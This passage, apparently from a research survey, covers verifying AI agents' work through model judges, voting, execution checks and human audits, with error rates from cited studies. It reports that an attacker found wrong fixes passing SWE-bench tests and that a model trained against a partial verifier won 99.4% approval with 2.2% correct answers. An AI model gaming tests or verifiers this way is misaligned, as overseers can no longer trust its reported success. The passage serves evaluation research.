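The small model would catch slightly more errors but would send a third of the correct verdicts for review. Combining small and frontier models in a vote had mixed results. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one set of answers, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the small models.

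### Execution checks and human audits

An execution check tests what the agent changed, such as whether a file exists or an order went through, so the agent's account of its work can't directly distort the result. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application before writing its checks. It approved 13.9% of failed runs on desktop tasks and 7.7% on phone tasks, compared with 27.9% and 15.4% for a judge that looked at images. However, it reached a verdict on only 78% of desktop runs and 82% of phone runs, and some of the improvement may come from treating the rest as failures. The ability to abstain is still useful in itself, and none of the robot evaluators in the previous section had it.

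Checks written without inspecting the application first were not much better than the image judge on desktop tasks, and slightly worse on phone tasks, where they approved 16.9% of failures. Tests can also be incomplete. According to Gupta and Joshi, an attacker that kept revising its attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software problems.

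A human audit can reveal errors that every automatic judge shares. In *VADE* (2026), finance and legal reviewers independently graded 60 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 24 of the 30 answers it had passed and 25 of the 30 it had failed. The sample is small, so the true share of passed answers that reviewers would reject could plausibly be from 8% to 39%.

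*Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares judges of deployed transaction agents with human review, recommends using the measured errors to correct the reported failure rate:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a judge catches one failure in five and never raises a false alarm, a flag rate of 2% implies a failure rate of 10%. This correction doesn't show which failures the judge missed. If the agent or its tasks change, an operator needs fresh human labels.

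Audits can also improve training. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the correct final digits. After ordinary training, the verifier approved 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the approved answers and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. An audit gave the exact answer in this task, but human verdicts are less certain. The people who labelled Wang and colleagues' phone runs agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences.
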